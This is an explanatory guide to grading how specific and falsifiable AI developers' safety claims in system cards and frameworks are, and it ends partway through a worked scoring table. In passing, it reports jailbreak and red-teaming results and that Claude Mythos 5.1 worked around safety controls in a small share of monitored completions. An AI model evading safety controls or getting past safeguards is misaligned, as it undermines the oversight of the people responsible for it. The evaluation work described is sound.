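# Grading how specific and falsifiable AI developers' safety claims are

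## What makes a safety claim checkable

Developers of large AI models publish documents about how dangerous those models are and what the developers have done about it. A **safety claim** is a developer's statement that a model has or lacks a dangerous property, or that the developer tested for a risk or reduced it. Regulators, customers and journalists rely heavily on these claims because hardly anyone outside the company can inspect the training or rerun the internal tests. Whether an outsider can check a claim depends in large part on how the developer worded it. Grading the claims means going through the documents passage by passage and giving each claim a category or score by written rules, which social scientists call **coding**. The rules let a second person repeat the work and see whether the scores agree.

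### Where the claims appear

A **system card**, which some developers call a model card or model report, accompanies a model's release and covers its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A **safety framework** is a standing policy on which capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Some developers also publish risk reports, which cover all of a company's models together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes how the company's documents connect. The policy sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The card covers whether the new model crosses them and whether it changes the overall assessment, which the risk report gives on its own schedule.

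The claims in these documents can be activity claims, result claims or commitments. An **activity claim** describes work the developer has done. Anthropic makes one when it writes in the card that "we therefore test our models extensively, both internally and with external partners", which would be just as true if the tests had gone badly. A **result claim** describes what the work found or achieved. For example, OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. The new model drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A **commitment** states what the developer will do, often if some condition is met. Anthropic, for instance, commits to evaluate its models regularly against its risk thresholds and to publish the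 findings.

A reader would check an activity claim against records of the work, and a result claim by examining the data or repeating the test. A reader can't check a commitment until its date arrives or its condition is met, and a word like "regularly" doesn't specify when that is.

### What a claim rules out

The idea that a good claim should be able to fail comes from the philosophy of science. In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from its imitations, Karl Popper (1957) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to see this ease as a weakness, because the theory fitted a man who tries to drown a child just as well as a man who gives his life trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied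 that starlight passing near the sun would shift by a calculable amount, which astronomers could look for during an eclipse. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded, "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." He counted vague prophecy among the tricks of soothsayers, since almost nothing that happens can prove it wrong.

A claim is **falsifiable** if some possible observation would show it to be false, and some claims are more falsifiable than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a theory is more informative the more testable and the less probable it is, so a statement that would hold almost whatever happened carries little information. Anthropic's card gives one finding in both a loose and a precise form. In the summary, the company writes that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests "somewhat more often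 than recent Claude models", which rules out only an equal or lower rate. Later it reports that 94.67% of responses were harmless, plus or minus 0.73 points, for prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to a conversation). That figure rules out any rate outside a band about 1.5 points wide.

A falsifiable claim may well be true. Thomas Nickles, in the encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability*, compares the word to "breakable", which does not mean broken.

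Popper also wanted scientists to decide what would refute a theory before they observe anything. In a safety test, this is a **falsification condition**, a stated result that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic comes close to stating one when it concludes that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for automated research. One of its two reasons is that it has not seen a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of its own progress, so seeing one would have removed that reason.

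Popper's idea of falsifiability only partly fits system cards. He was thinking of universal laws, which one counterexample refutes, but most claims in a system card concern past tests or rates, and a single bad answer does not refute a rate of 94.67%. Nickles also describes the physicist Pierre Duhem's objection that a prediction rests on auxiliary assumptions, so a defender can always keep the claim by blaming one of them, such as the assumption that the grading program works. And a falsifiable claim can be false, like the claim that the earth is flat. A grader can still ask, as Popper did, how much a claim rules out.

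### Verifiable claims in AI governance

Brundage, Avin and colleagues, a large group from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, brought the idea into AI governance in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They objected that AI companies had adopted non-binding ethics principles, while outsiders could not tell whether the companies' conduct matched them. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely the statements are to be true. They did not require certainty, and they distinguished their use of "verifiable" from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof.

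Brundage and colleagues' sample claims include a developer's promises to follow the data usage protocols it has specified and to act in line with society's interests. An auditor who had the protocols could catch a breach of the first promise, but it is hard to imagine what would settle a dispute about the second. Brundage and colleagues judged that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess from public information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still finds companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove.

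Their definition combines several properties that a grader has to keep apart. **Specificity** is how fully a claim states its method, quantities, conditions and outcome. **Falsifiability** is whether any possible observation would count against the claim. **Verifiability**, in the narrower sense a grader needs, is whether a particular reader can get at the evidence. All three are separate from whether the claim is true.

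The claim "Nobody can jailbreak this model" is highly falsifiable, since one successful jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards) refutes it. But it is hardly specific, because it includes no method, quantity or conditions.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This claim is also falsifiable, but checking it requires the company's logs, which readers don't have. An outside party could examine the logs and provide an **attestation**, a statement that it has seen and checked the details.

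A specific claim can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the card described a grading change for one capability test that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the test (Anthropic, 2026). The sentence about testing "extensively" is very probably true, but almost no observation could show it to be false.

### Rewriting "extensive red-teaming"

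Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, using people or programs, to find its failures before somebody else does. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a way to explore a system's risks and for developers to show that they pay attention to misuse. People tend to describe it with adjectives of degree. SecurityWeek reported "extensive internal red-teaming" by Anthropic before the release of Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI wrote of "intensive automated red-teaming" in an account of how it prepared Astra.

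Four elements make such a phrase a claim that a reader could prove wrong. The method is what the testers did, and to which system. The quantity is how much they did. The conditions include the tasks, the safeguards in force and the **elicitation**, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts the testers used to bring out what the model can do. The outcome is what happened. The table adds these elements one at a time, using Anthropic's facts about a round of tests on Fable 5.1 by Trajectory Labs, a contracted outside firm.

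| Element added | Wording | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| None | We carried out extensive red-teaming. | Proof that nobody did any red-teaming worth the name |
| Method | Trajectory Labs red-teamed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1. | A denial by the firm, or evidence that it tested some other model |
| Quantity | It spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. | Logs with far fewer hours or requests |
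| Conditions | It worked on isolated test tasks, each of which required a working exploit for a publicly documented software flaw. | Task files that ask for something easier |
| Outcome | With Fable 5.1 alone it obtained no working end-to-end exploit in any task, and it found no universal jailbreak. | One transcript in which Fable 5.1 alone produced such an exploit, or one technique that worked across the tasks |

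Through the fourth row, the wording is still an activity claim. By then it is easy to refute, but only as a description of the work done, and the reader has learned nothing about the model. Adding the outcome makes it a result claim. Without the conditions, though, "no exploit" would mean little, because the reader wouldn't know how hard the tasks were or what help the testers had.

A summary that left out the word "alone" would make this true claim false. Anthropic reports that in four sessions the testers did end up with an exploit, with the help of a second, less capable model.

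Even the full version covers only what one firm found. It would still be true if someone else broke the safeguards the next day, and so would Anthropic's broader statement that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for the model. A claim that no such jailbreak exists would rule out far more. Anthropic does not make that claim, and writes that it does not expect its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, to be perfectly robust. Seventy-four hours is also less than two working weeks for one person. Readers can argue about whether that is enough because the claim gives a number instead of saying "extensive".

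### Hollow processes

A developer could supply all four elements and then ignore the result. A **hollow process** is safety work that is documented or done routinely but does not change what the company builds or releases.

In 2018 Andrew Rae and colleagues, who study safety in industries older than AI, used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operational work safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) describes the three mechanisms that Rae's group identified. Organisations duplicate checks that serve the same function, apply rules where they don't belong (such as having office staff follow the protocols for dangerous field work), and specify simple precautions in so much detail that they become a burden. Clutter then builds up because adding a procedure is easier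 than removing one. An accident often prompts a new form, but occasions to abolish an old one are rare.

Raheemy and colleagues concluded from three focus groups and visits to 11 construction sites that clutter is waste in the way people actually carry out a safety activity. A useful check can become clutter if it is poorly designed or delivered. They also warn that paperwork can create a false sense of security where the controls themselves are missing.

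Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injury, but it also serves other purposes. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. A red-team exercise can fail in this way if the release goes ahead on the same date, with the same safeguards, whatever the testers find. A detailed write-up does not prevent this, since excessive detail is itself one of the causes of clutter, meaning safety work that does not contribute to the safety of work.

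Outsiders rarely see how a company tested its model, so they have to judge the testing from the wording of the claim. Vague wording may be a sign of weak testing, since a company that never counted its attempts cannot truthfully report the count. But claims can also be vague because of legal caution, secrecy about attack methods, or the brevity of a summary. The "extensive internal red-teaming" of Claude Fable 5, for example, produced specific results. According to SC Media, Anthropic's internal automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks the company called mostly simple. A public bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A reader who saw only the word "extensive" could not have distinguished this testing from a company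 trying a dozen prompts.

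## Choosing the documents and extracting the claims

Scoring a developer's safety claims requires deciding which documents to read and where one claim ends and the next begins. These decisions can change the result substantially. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often AI developers change the commitments in their safety frameworks without identifying the change in their own account of the revision. Developers did not identify 64% of material changes when Zhu counted by commitment and used the stricter of two standards. The figure was 49% when Zhu counted by section.

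### Documents and versions

An analyst first lists the developers, models, kinds of document and dates the study covers. System cards and safety frameworks usually need separate lists. Zhu left out system cards because they report on a single moment, but Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) studied a single card, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*.

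Developers sometimes change a file without changing its web address or version label. Zhu tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that developers had replaced this way, two of them with material changes. OpenAI dates the GPT-5 card August 7, 2025, but it added a section on the model's written reasoning to the web page on April 24, 2026. Khuu and colleagues cite the card's PDF without a version date, so someone who repeats their count from the web page may be reading a different document.

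Zhu addressed this by saving each file as published, with a note of its source and a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Zhu compiled the list of versions from the developers' own pages and announcements and from the Internet Archive, and used other people's trackers only for leads. Without these precautions, errors can get in, as they did in the research dossier that Samadi (2026) started from for a self-published guide, *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*. The dossier misdated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by five months and relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework when version 3.1 was current.

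The scope should also include companion documents, because when a commitment disappears from a framework, the developer may have dropped it or moved it to another publication. Zhu had to collect nine companion documents to tell which had happened.

### What counts as one claim

Khuu and colleagues count a passage in a system card as a claim if it describes something the system or model can or cannot do, or a threat that the developer has reduced. They divide a full claim about a threat into the threat, the effort and the outcome. In their example, the threat is that the model leaks personal information, the effort is better data filtering, and the outcome is better performance than earlier models. A full claim can therefore combine an activity claim (the filtering) with a result claim (the performance). Readers check these in different ways, so it is better for a grader to list them separately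 and link them.

Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the developer is its grammatical subject and it contains a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may", or describes a practice in the present tense. Zhu excludes definitions, general descriptions of risk and reports of past evaluations. Excluding past evaluations suits frameworks, but it would remove most of the result claims from a system card.

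Samadi also counts implicit claims, such as a table of scores that suggests a risk is under control. The analyst should list these claims but mark them as inferred, since the developer could fairly deny having made them.

Deciding how finely to split a sentence is harder. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) studied how to break text from language models into claims that someone can check one at a time. They point out that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They therefore judge a set of extracted claims by properties other than how finely it is split.

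One standard for extracting claims is entailment, which means that if the source passage is true, the extracted claim must be true as well. Another is coverage, which means that the list of claims includes everything verifiable in the text and leaves out what is unverifiable. A grader of safety claims has to include the unverifiable statements too, because they are part of what the grading is meant to find.

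Metropolitansky and Larson also want each claim to make sense by itself and keep its original meaning. They think missing context matters if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. For example, OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 card that the model "refused every prompt" in some tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This applies only to the agent tests (in which the model carries out a task with tools) and the long-form tests, with safeguards on. Refusals were rare or absent in SecureBio's question-and-answer benchmarks, but the quoted words alone suggest that the model refused everything SecureBio asked.

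A workable rule for safety claims is to split a sentence only when one part could be false while the other is true and a reader would need different evidence for each. For example, OpenAI writes that one GPT-5 model has a hallucination rate 26% lower than its predecessor's, and that another has a rate 65% lower than its own predecessor's. Those are two claims because they rest on two comparisons.

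### Headlines, footnotes and claims that lean on other documents

Developers often make the same claim twice, loosely in the introduction and precisely in the body. OpenAI introduces GPT-5 with "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" and gives the two percentages later. An appendix to the card shows that OpenAI instructed a model to list the factual claims in another model's answers and to include repeated claims only once. Applying that rule to safety claims would discard useful information. An analyst should record both versions and link them so that readers can see whether the precise version supports the looser one.

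An extracted claim has to keep its qualifiers. Anthropic writes in the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model "poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Extracting only the first half would leave out the increase in risk.

Notes under a table can change what the numbers mean. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model scores 0.507 on a test of whether it avoids encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance, and the October version scores 0.976. A note under the table says that the test did not exist when the August model launched. Someone who copied the scores without the note could wrongly conclude that OpenAI knew about the low score when it released the model. Footnotes can also contain claims. Zhu found a footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework saying that models derived from a model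 below the "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention it.

Some claims depend on another document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the safety approach for that model as "similar to previous models in this series". Anthropic supports its view of Claude Opus 5 partly by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. OpenAI's GPT-5 card refers readers to the earlier ChatGPT agent card for an account of how someone might misuse the model in biology. It also describes its section on biological safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. The analyst should name the other document in the entry and note whether outsiders can read it. The entry should also include the relevant wording if the document is public,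 or mark that part of the support as unavailable to outsiders if it is internal.

### Recording the passage

For every commitment, Zhu's data contain the exact wording from both versions of the framework, the reason for the coding and a confidence grade. Zhu also compared every quoted field with the stored files. These 2,130 checks established that the quotations were accurate, but not that the coding was right. Samadi's template adds the organisation, the document version and the section.

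Analysts need to record their own inferences separately from what a document states. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of studies on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), has one column for what a study explicitly contains and another for what the reviewers inferred. The second column makes the review more complete, but the reviewers warn that it can blur the line between observation and inference. Metropolitansky and Larson mark inferences by putting inferred context in brackets inside the claim.

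An entry for the GPT-5 card's passage on BBQ, a published set of questions that test a model for social bias, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document and version | GPT-5 System Card, dated August 7, 2025; web page with the section added on April 24, 2026 |
| Place | Section 3.12, "Fairness and Bias: BBQ Evaluation" |
| Exact text | "We evaluated models on the BBQ evaluation." |
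| Kind of claim | Activity claim, followed by result claims in a table of scores and two sentences of comparison |
| Analyst's inference | OpenAI offers the scores as evidence that the model is fair |
| Other documents needed | The paper that introduced BBQ |

The word "fairness" appears only in the heading of that passage, so an analyst who skipped headings would have no fairness claim to record.

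### The 74 claims in the GPT-5 card

Khuu and colleagues work in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that defines what a system has to do. Engineers normally write requirements before they build, but Khuu's group started from OpenAI's claims and inferred which requirements the company seemed to be trying to meet.

Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, marked the claims in the card. They then settled the list with an expert in requirements and safety-critical systems, over three weeks and about ten hours of meetings, or roughly eight minutes of discussion per claim. The annotators next derived requirements from the claims, and all three merged similar requirements, which left 74 claims and 22 requirements.

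Much of the group's work was interpreting words. For each ambiguous term, they recorded whether the definition came from the card or from them. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A biased answer doesn't necessarily do that, so the group did not count the bias test towards the deception requirement. They took their definition of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, from Wikipedia.

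The claims were very unevenly distributed across the requirements. Of the 74 claims, 29 (39%) counted towards the requirement on chemical and biological capabilities, and 23 of those counted towards no other requirement. The requirement for a proper safeguard architecture came next with 14, while fairness and the ability to work in many languages had one each. The counts add up to 167 because one claim can count towards several requirements. Seven claims each counted towards the same eight requirements, so a correction to any one of those passages would affect all eight.

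The counts partly reflect how OpenAI laid out the card. It reports each biological test under its own heading, but compresses four fairness comparisons (two models, each on two kinds of question) into two sentences. A stricter splitting rule would give fairness four claims instead of one, still far fewer than 29. Other model cards neglect fairness too. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed ten model cards along with ethics guidelines and earlier studies, and found that developers mostly document capabilities and reliability and overlook fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

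A count of claims can hide a lack of direct evidence. Three claims counted towards the requirement on emotional dependency, but Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card that directly supported it. OpenAI wrote that it was "actively researching" situations involving emotional dependency or distress, that it was consulting clinicians, and that it expected to share more soon. This is an activity claim and a commitment, which a reader could not yet have checked in August 2025. The October addendum largely met the commitment by reporting scores for emotional reliance, but a study of one document cannot take that into account.

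Another team might also have linked the evidence differently. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Microsoft's red team tested whether the model fosters emotional dependency and found that it could respond better to some users in distress. Khuu and colleagues have a separate, general requirement that lists the same three groups of harms as Microsoft's exercise. If they had counted Microsoft's finding towards the emotional dependency requirement, that requirement would have had some evidence, though not all of it favourable.

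They caution that their results do not extend to other cards, although these results agree with their earlier, preliminary look at cards for one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Toulmin's scheme and the fairness claim

To show how well OpenAI supported its claims, which a count of them doesn't measure, Khuu and colleagues drew diagrams based on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin distinguished the **claim**, the **grounds** (the facts offered in its support) and the **warrant** (the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim). In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the grounds are that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. People often leave the warrant unstated, and a listener can accept the grounds but reject the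 warrant.

A **justification diagram**, which Thomas Polacsek introduced in 2016, adapts this scheme for engineers. It has a conclusion at the top, one or more strategies beneath it, and evidence at the bottom. The conclusion corresponds to Toulmin's claim and the evidence to his grounds. The strategy takes the place of the warrant, but it usually names a method without stating the rule behind it.

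Khuu and colleagues' diagram for fairness has just three boxes. The conclusion is "GPT-5 is fair", the strategy is to benchmark the model's biases, and the evidence is the BBQ result. In Toulmin's terms, the argument still needs a warrant, such as "a model that does well on BBQ is fair". OpenAI does not state one, define fairness, or say what score would be good enough. Khuu and colleagues cite research that gives reason to doubt such a warrant. It found that a Korean version of BBQ needed new questions to cover biases specific to Korean culture.

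The grounds are mixed as well. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 reasoning model scored slightly lower than its predecessor, o3, on questions whose answer is in the text provided. OpenAI never writes that GPT-5 is fair. The annotators inferred that conclusion from a heading and a table, so the diagram shows a gap in an argument that they partly wrote.

### What the biological and chemical claims depend on

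The same difficulty affects the requirement with the most claims. Khuu and colleagues worded it as "GPT-5 shall exhibit little to no chemical or biological (CB) capabilities", with performance similar to or lower than that of earlier models. By Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment test, the card does not support this wording. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having High capability and applied the matching safeguards. Khuu and colleagues did not check their wording with the people who wrote the card, and they suggest interviewing system card writers in future work.

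Their diagram for this requirement has a chemical branch and a biological one. OpenAI discusses the two together, and separating them showed that it had supported them unequally. The chemical branch rests on a single threshold assessment and the safeguards. The biological branch rests on the safeguards and on three further strategies about how much the model could help someone cause biological harm. OpenAI explains in the card that biological threats are potentially more severe, so it tests those first and uses the results as an indicator for the whole category. The chemical conclusion therefore needs its own warrant: that a model's biological results are a good guide to its chemical abilities.

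Both branches depend on the conclusion that the safeguards are in place and effective. That conclusion accounts for half the evidence for the requirement. Khuu and colleagues add that if the safeguards failed, the damage would probably be irreparable. A map of which claims support which can't establish that, because the damage would also depend on what an attacker could do with the model's answers, but it does show a grader which passages matter most.

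In those passages, OpenAI claims that with the safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's automated filters for GPT-5, so it reprints the earlier test results instead of testing them again. On deliberately difficult examples, the main filter caught 84% of the content it should have flagged. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI said it was fixing the problem. A complete entry for the claim would include these results, the ChatGPT agent card for the threat model, and a note that the internal Safeguards Report is not public.

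## Scoring claims and adding up the scores

Comparing developers requires a score for each extracted claim and a rule for combining the scores. Analysts have used several scales, and the same sentence can pass on one and fail on another. In the model card for its 2025 model Llama 4, Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model's ability "to automate cyberattacks, identify and exploit security vulnerabilities, and automate harmful workflows". It gave no method or results. A program that searches model cards for safety keywords would record that this one covers cyberattacks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, rated the passage as having "minimal details". Academic researchers who scored Llama 4 for a transparency index gave Meta no point for evaluating the model's risks.

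### Yes-or-no indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, giving a point for each yes. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people build other products on.) The questions range from the water a company used in training to its protection of whistleblowers, and ten concern the model's risks and the developer's measures against them. For each question, the team described what would earn the point and gave an example of a sufficient disclosure, so that other people can repeat the scoring.

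Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM also published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence on whether their safety measures work, and none made that evidence reproducible.

A yes-or-no scale suits simple facts, such as whether the prompts are public. It can't record degrees, so a company that publishes one table of risk results can earn the same point as one that publishes a hundred pages. It also can't show which part of a question a company failed. For example, the question on evaluating risks requires both testing before release and publication at release. Google got no point on it for Gemini 2.5, although the Future of Life Institute rated the detail in Google's cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro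 as high.

Companies also earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. For example, a company that publishes results on the effectiveness of its safety measures earns that point even if the results are bad. For some questions, Wan and colleagues gave a point to a company that said it did not have the information and named the supplier that did.

Before finalising the scores, the team sent them to the companies. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, to 40.69. Nearly a quarter of the final average came from this exchange. A grader who works only from published documents should expect to miss things, so it would help to let developers reply before publishing the scores.

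### Levels of detail

A scale with several levels can separate a passing mention from a full account. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated each topic in a model's documentation as absent, mentioned (superficial or vague) or detailed (substantive, specific and actionable). Of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where companies and individuals share models, about 65% addressed safety evaluation, but rarely in depth.

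Mamirov and colleagues then combined the ratings of 50 models into weighted scores. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, for 20%. The finer weights are harder to justify. Red-teaming results count for 1% and the model's architecture for 4%, so a developer gains more by describing the architecture than by publishing red-teaming results, although resistance to jailbreaks counts for a separate 4%. The paper's text refers to 23 scored subsections but its table of weights lists 36, a discrepancy that anyone repeating the work would have to resolve.

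xAI is among the highest-scoring companies on this scale, with about 80%, but Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. The gap is partly because Wan's team scored Grok 3, for which the Future of Life Institute could find no relevant model card, while Mamirov's team reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, which has one.

Scores also depend on which topics are covered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also covers Grok 4.1, and its reviewers gave xAI a D- for risk assessment. One of them complained of "gaping holes", and the institute cites the lack of any data on AI research and development, which would come from testing whether a model could speed up or automate the building of better AI. Mamirov's team has no field for that risk, so the omission did not lower xAI's score on their scale.

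In its July 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute graded the level of detail as high, moderate or minimal for each company and type of risk. It also noted whether the company gave numbers and whether it compared the model with people or with other models. It rated Anthropic's biological and chemical tests of Claude 4 Opus high, with more than ten evaluations and comparisons with both people and other models. The boundaries between levels left room for judgement, and one entry for OpenAI reads "Moderate to High".

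The institute also counted pages, but page count is a poor guide to detail. Google's 17-page card got a "high" for its cyber tests, while OpenAI's 31.5-page card got a "moderate" for the same risk.

For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute described the tests at more length, setting out for each model and risk what the company concluded, why, which tests it ran and how. Meta's entry is now long. Meta reported that its newer model, Muse Spark, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological risks without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". xAI's entry on cyber risk lists two benchmarks and no risk tier.

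Seven outside experts then graded the companies from this evidence, which covers 37 indicators in six areas. They gave each company a letter grade for each area they reviewed and chose how much each indicator should count. This lets an expert mark down a company for a serious gap that a checklist would treat as one missing item. But nobody can recompute the grade from the evidence, as they could if it were based on yes-or-no answers. The institute adds that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A specific but false claim could therefore raise a company's grade.

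More specialised scales exist for single kinds of document, such as the STREAM criteria for test reports and a 65-criterion scoring of safety frameworks.

### Coding cards by the thousand

Hundreds of thousands of model cards are too many to score by hand. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and used a program to search them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. The program found such sections in 64,116 cards, but 54,448 of those (about 85%) had no substantive information about risk.

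Most of the 85% are blank cards rather than vague claims. In 52,983 of the cards, the developer had left the default template unfilled, and others only referred the reader to another card. The figure reflects how casually people document the models they upload and can't be used to judge how a large developer words a system card.

The other 9,668 cards are better evidence on wording. Rao and colleagues extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from them, many of them copies. Some mentions are so general that they would fit almost any model, such as "makes mistakes" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Others name a particular language, dialect or kind of input that the model handles badly.

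The team used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks and sort them into categories. They adjusted their instructions until the output matched human coding on a test sample, and measured 90% agreement on 50 cards for extraction and 84% on 50 risks for sorting. With a sample of 50, the true rate for sorting could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. On a larger repository of 967 risks that other researchers had sorted by hand, agreement was 83%. Many of the mismatches there involved risks that fit more than one category, so a human coder could have made the same choices.

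A simpler method is to count keywords. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. (Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model.) Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had fields about safety. The cards of 288 models contained a keyword on information security, and the cards of 256 contained a keyword on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters. A keyword match doesn't show whether the developer tested for the risk, warned about it or used the word in some other sense.

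In the safety sections, the group found what they call "non-operational safety claims". These are general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", that don't describe how the developers tested the model, what failures they saw or what kinds of attack weaken its safeguards. In the terms used for grading, these claims lack a method, an outcome and conditions. The word "may" also makes the disclaimer almost impossible to refute, since even a model that never produced anything harmful would not contradict it. Chae and colleagues write that such claims are frequent, but their survey counted keywords and documents, so it doesn't show how frequent they are.

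They found that the number of safety keywords depends on who made the model, with many in cards from Meta and Google and few in cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Because each company tends to repeat its own style, 500 cards amount to far fewer than 500 independent observations. Rao's group had a more extreme version of this problem, since 96% of the risk sections they collected were exact copies of others.

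Small coding rules can also change a count substantially. Chae's group reported that 21.2% of the models had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with a model. The group left out Alibaba's policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so including that policy would have raised the figure to about 40%.

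Language models can do more than keyword searches. Mamirov's team had three language models rate each topic and took the majority verdict, which cost less than $3 for the 50 models assessed. Majority voting makes random errors less likely, but all three raters may share a tendency to mistake confident prose for detail.

For the six companies that had not written their own reports, Wan and colleagues compared how well an AI agent and human researchers found relevant disclosures. On average, there were 13 questions per company on which the agent found material the researchers had missed, and eight on which it missed material they had found. The agent did best when the information was scattered over many web pages, and worst when it had to read a few documents closely. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, and spotting these took expertise. Grading a system card mostly means reading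 one long document closely, so a program is probably more useful for finding passages than for giving the final score.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a claim "prompt-testable", regardless of how detailed it is, if someone could write prompts whose answers would be evidence about the behaviour it describes. For example, a claim that a model refuses certain requests is prompt-testable. Other prompt-testable claims, such as those about accuracy or supportiveness, need a more complicated rule for judging the answers. This label helps an outsider decide which claims to test, whereas the scales above mostly measure how much the developer has disclosed.

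### A worked rubric

None of these scales directly measures whether a claim has a method, a quantity, conditions and an outcome. A simple rubric can score each of these elements 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 8 points. The version below is an illustration, not a published standard.

| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | No activity named | A general label, such as "red-teaming" | What the testers did, and to which version of the system |
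| Quantity | None, or only an adjective | A loose amount, such as "hundreds of prompts" | A number with a unit |
| Conditions | None | Some, such as whether safeguards were on | The tasks, safeguards and elicitation, in enough detail to set up a similar test |
| Outcome | None | A direction only, such as "improved" | A definite result that could have come out differently |

Consider three statements about an imaginary model, with invented figures:

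- **A:** "We carried out extensive red-teaming."
- **B:** "Forty outside testers spent 900 hours red-teaming the model."
- **C:** "Forty outside testers spent 900 hours trying to get the release version, with all safeguards on, to answer 200 prohibited biology questions from a published list. They could use any wording and had up to 50 attempts per question, without other software. They succeeded on 6 of the 200."

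| Statement | Method | Quantity | Conditions | Outcome | Sum | Weakest element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
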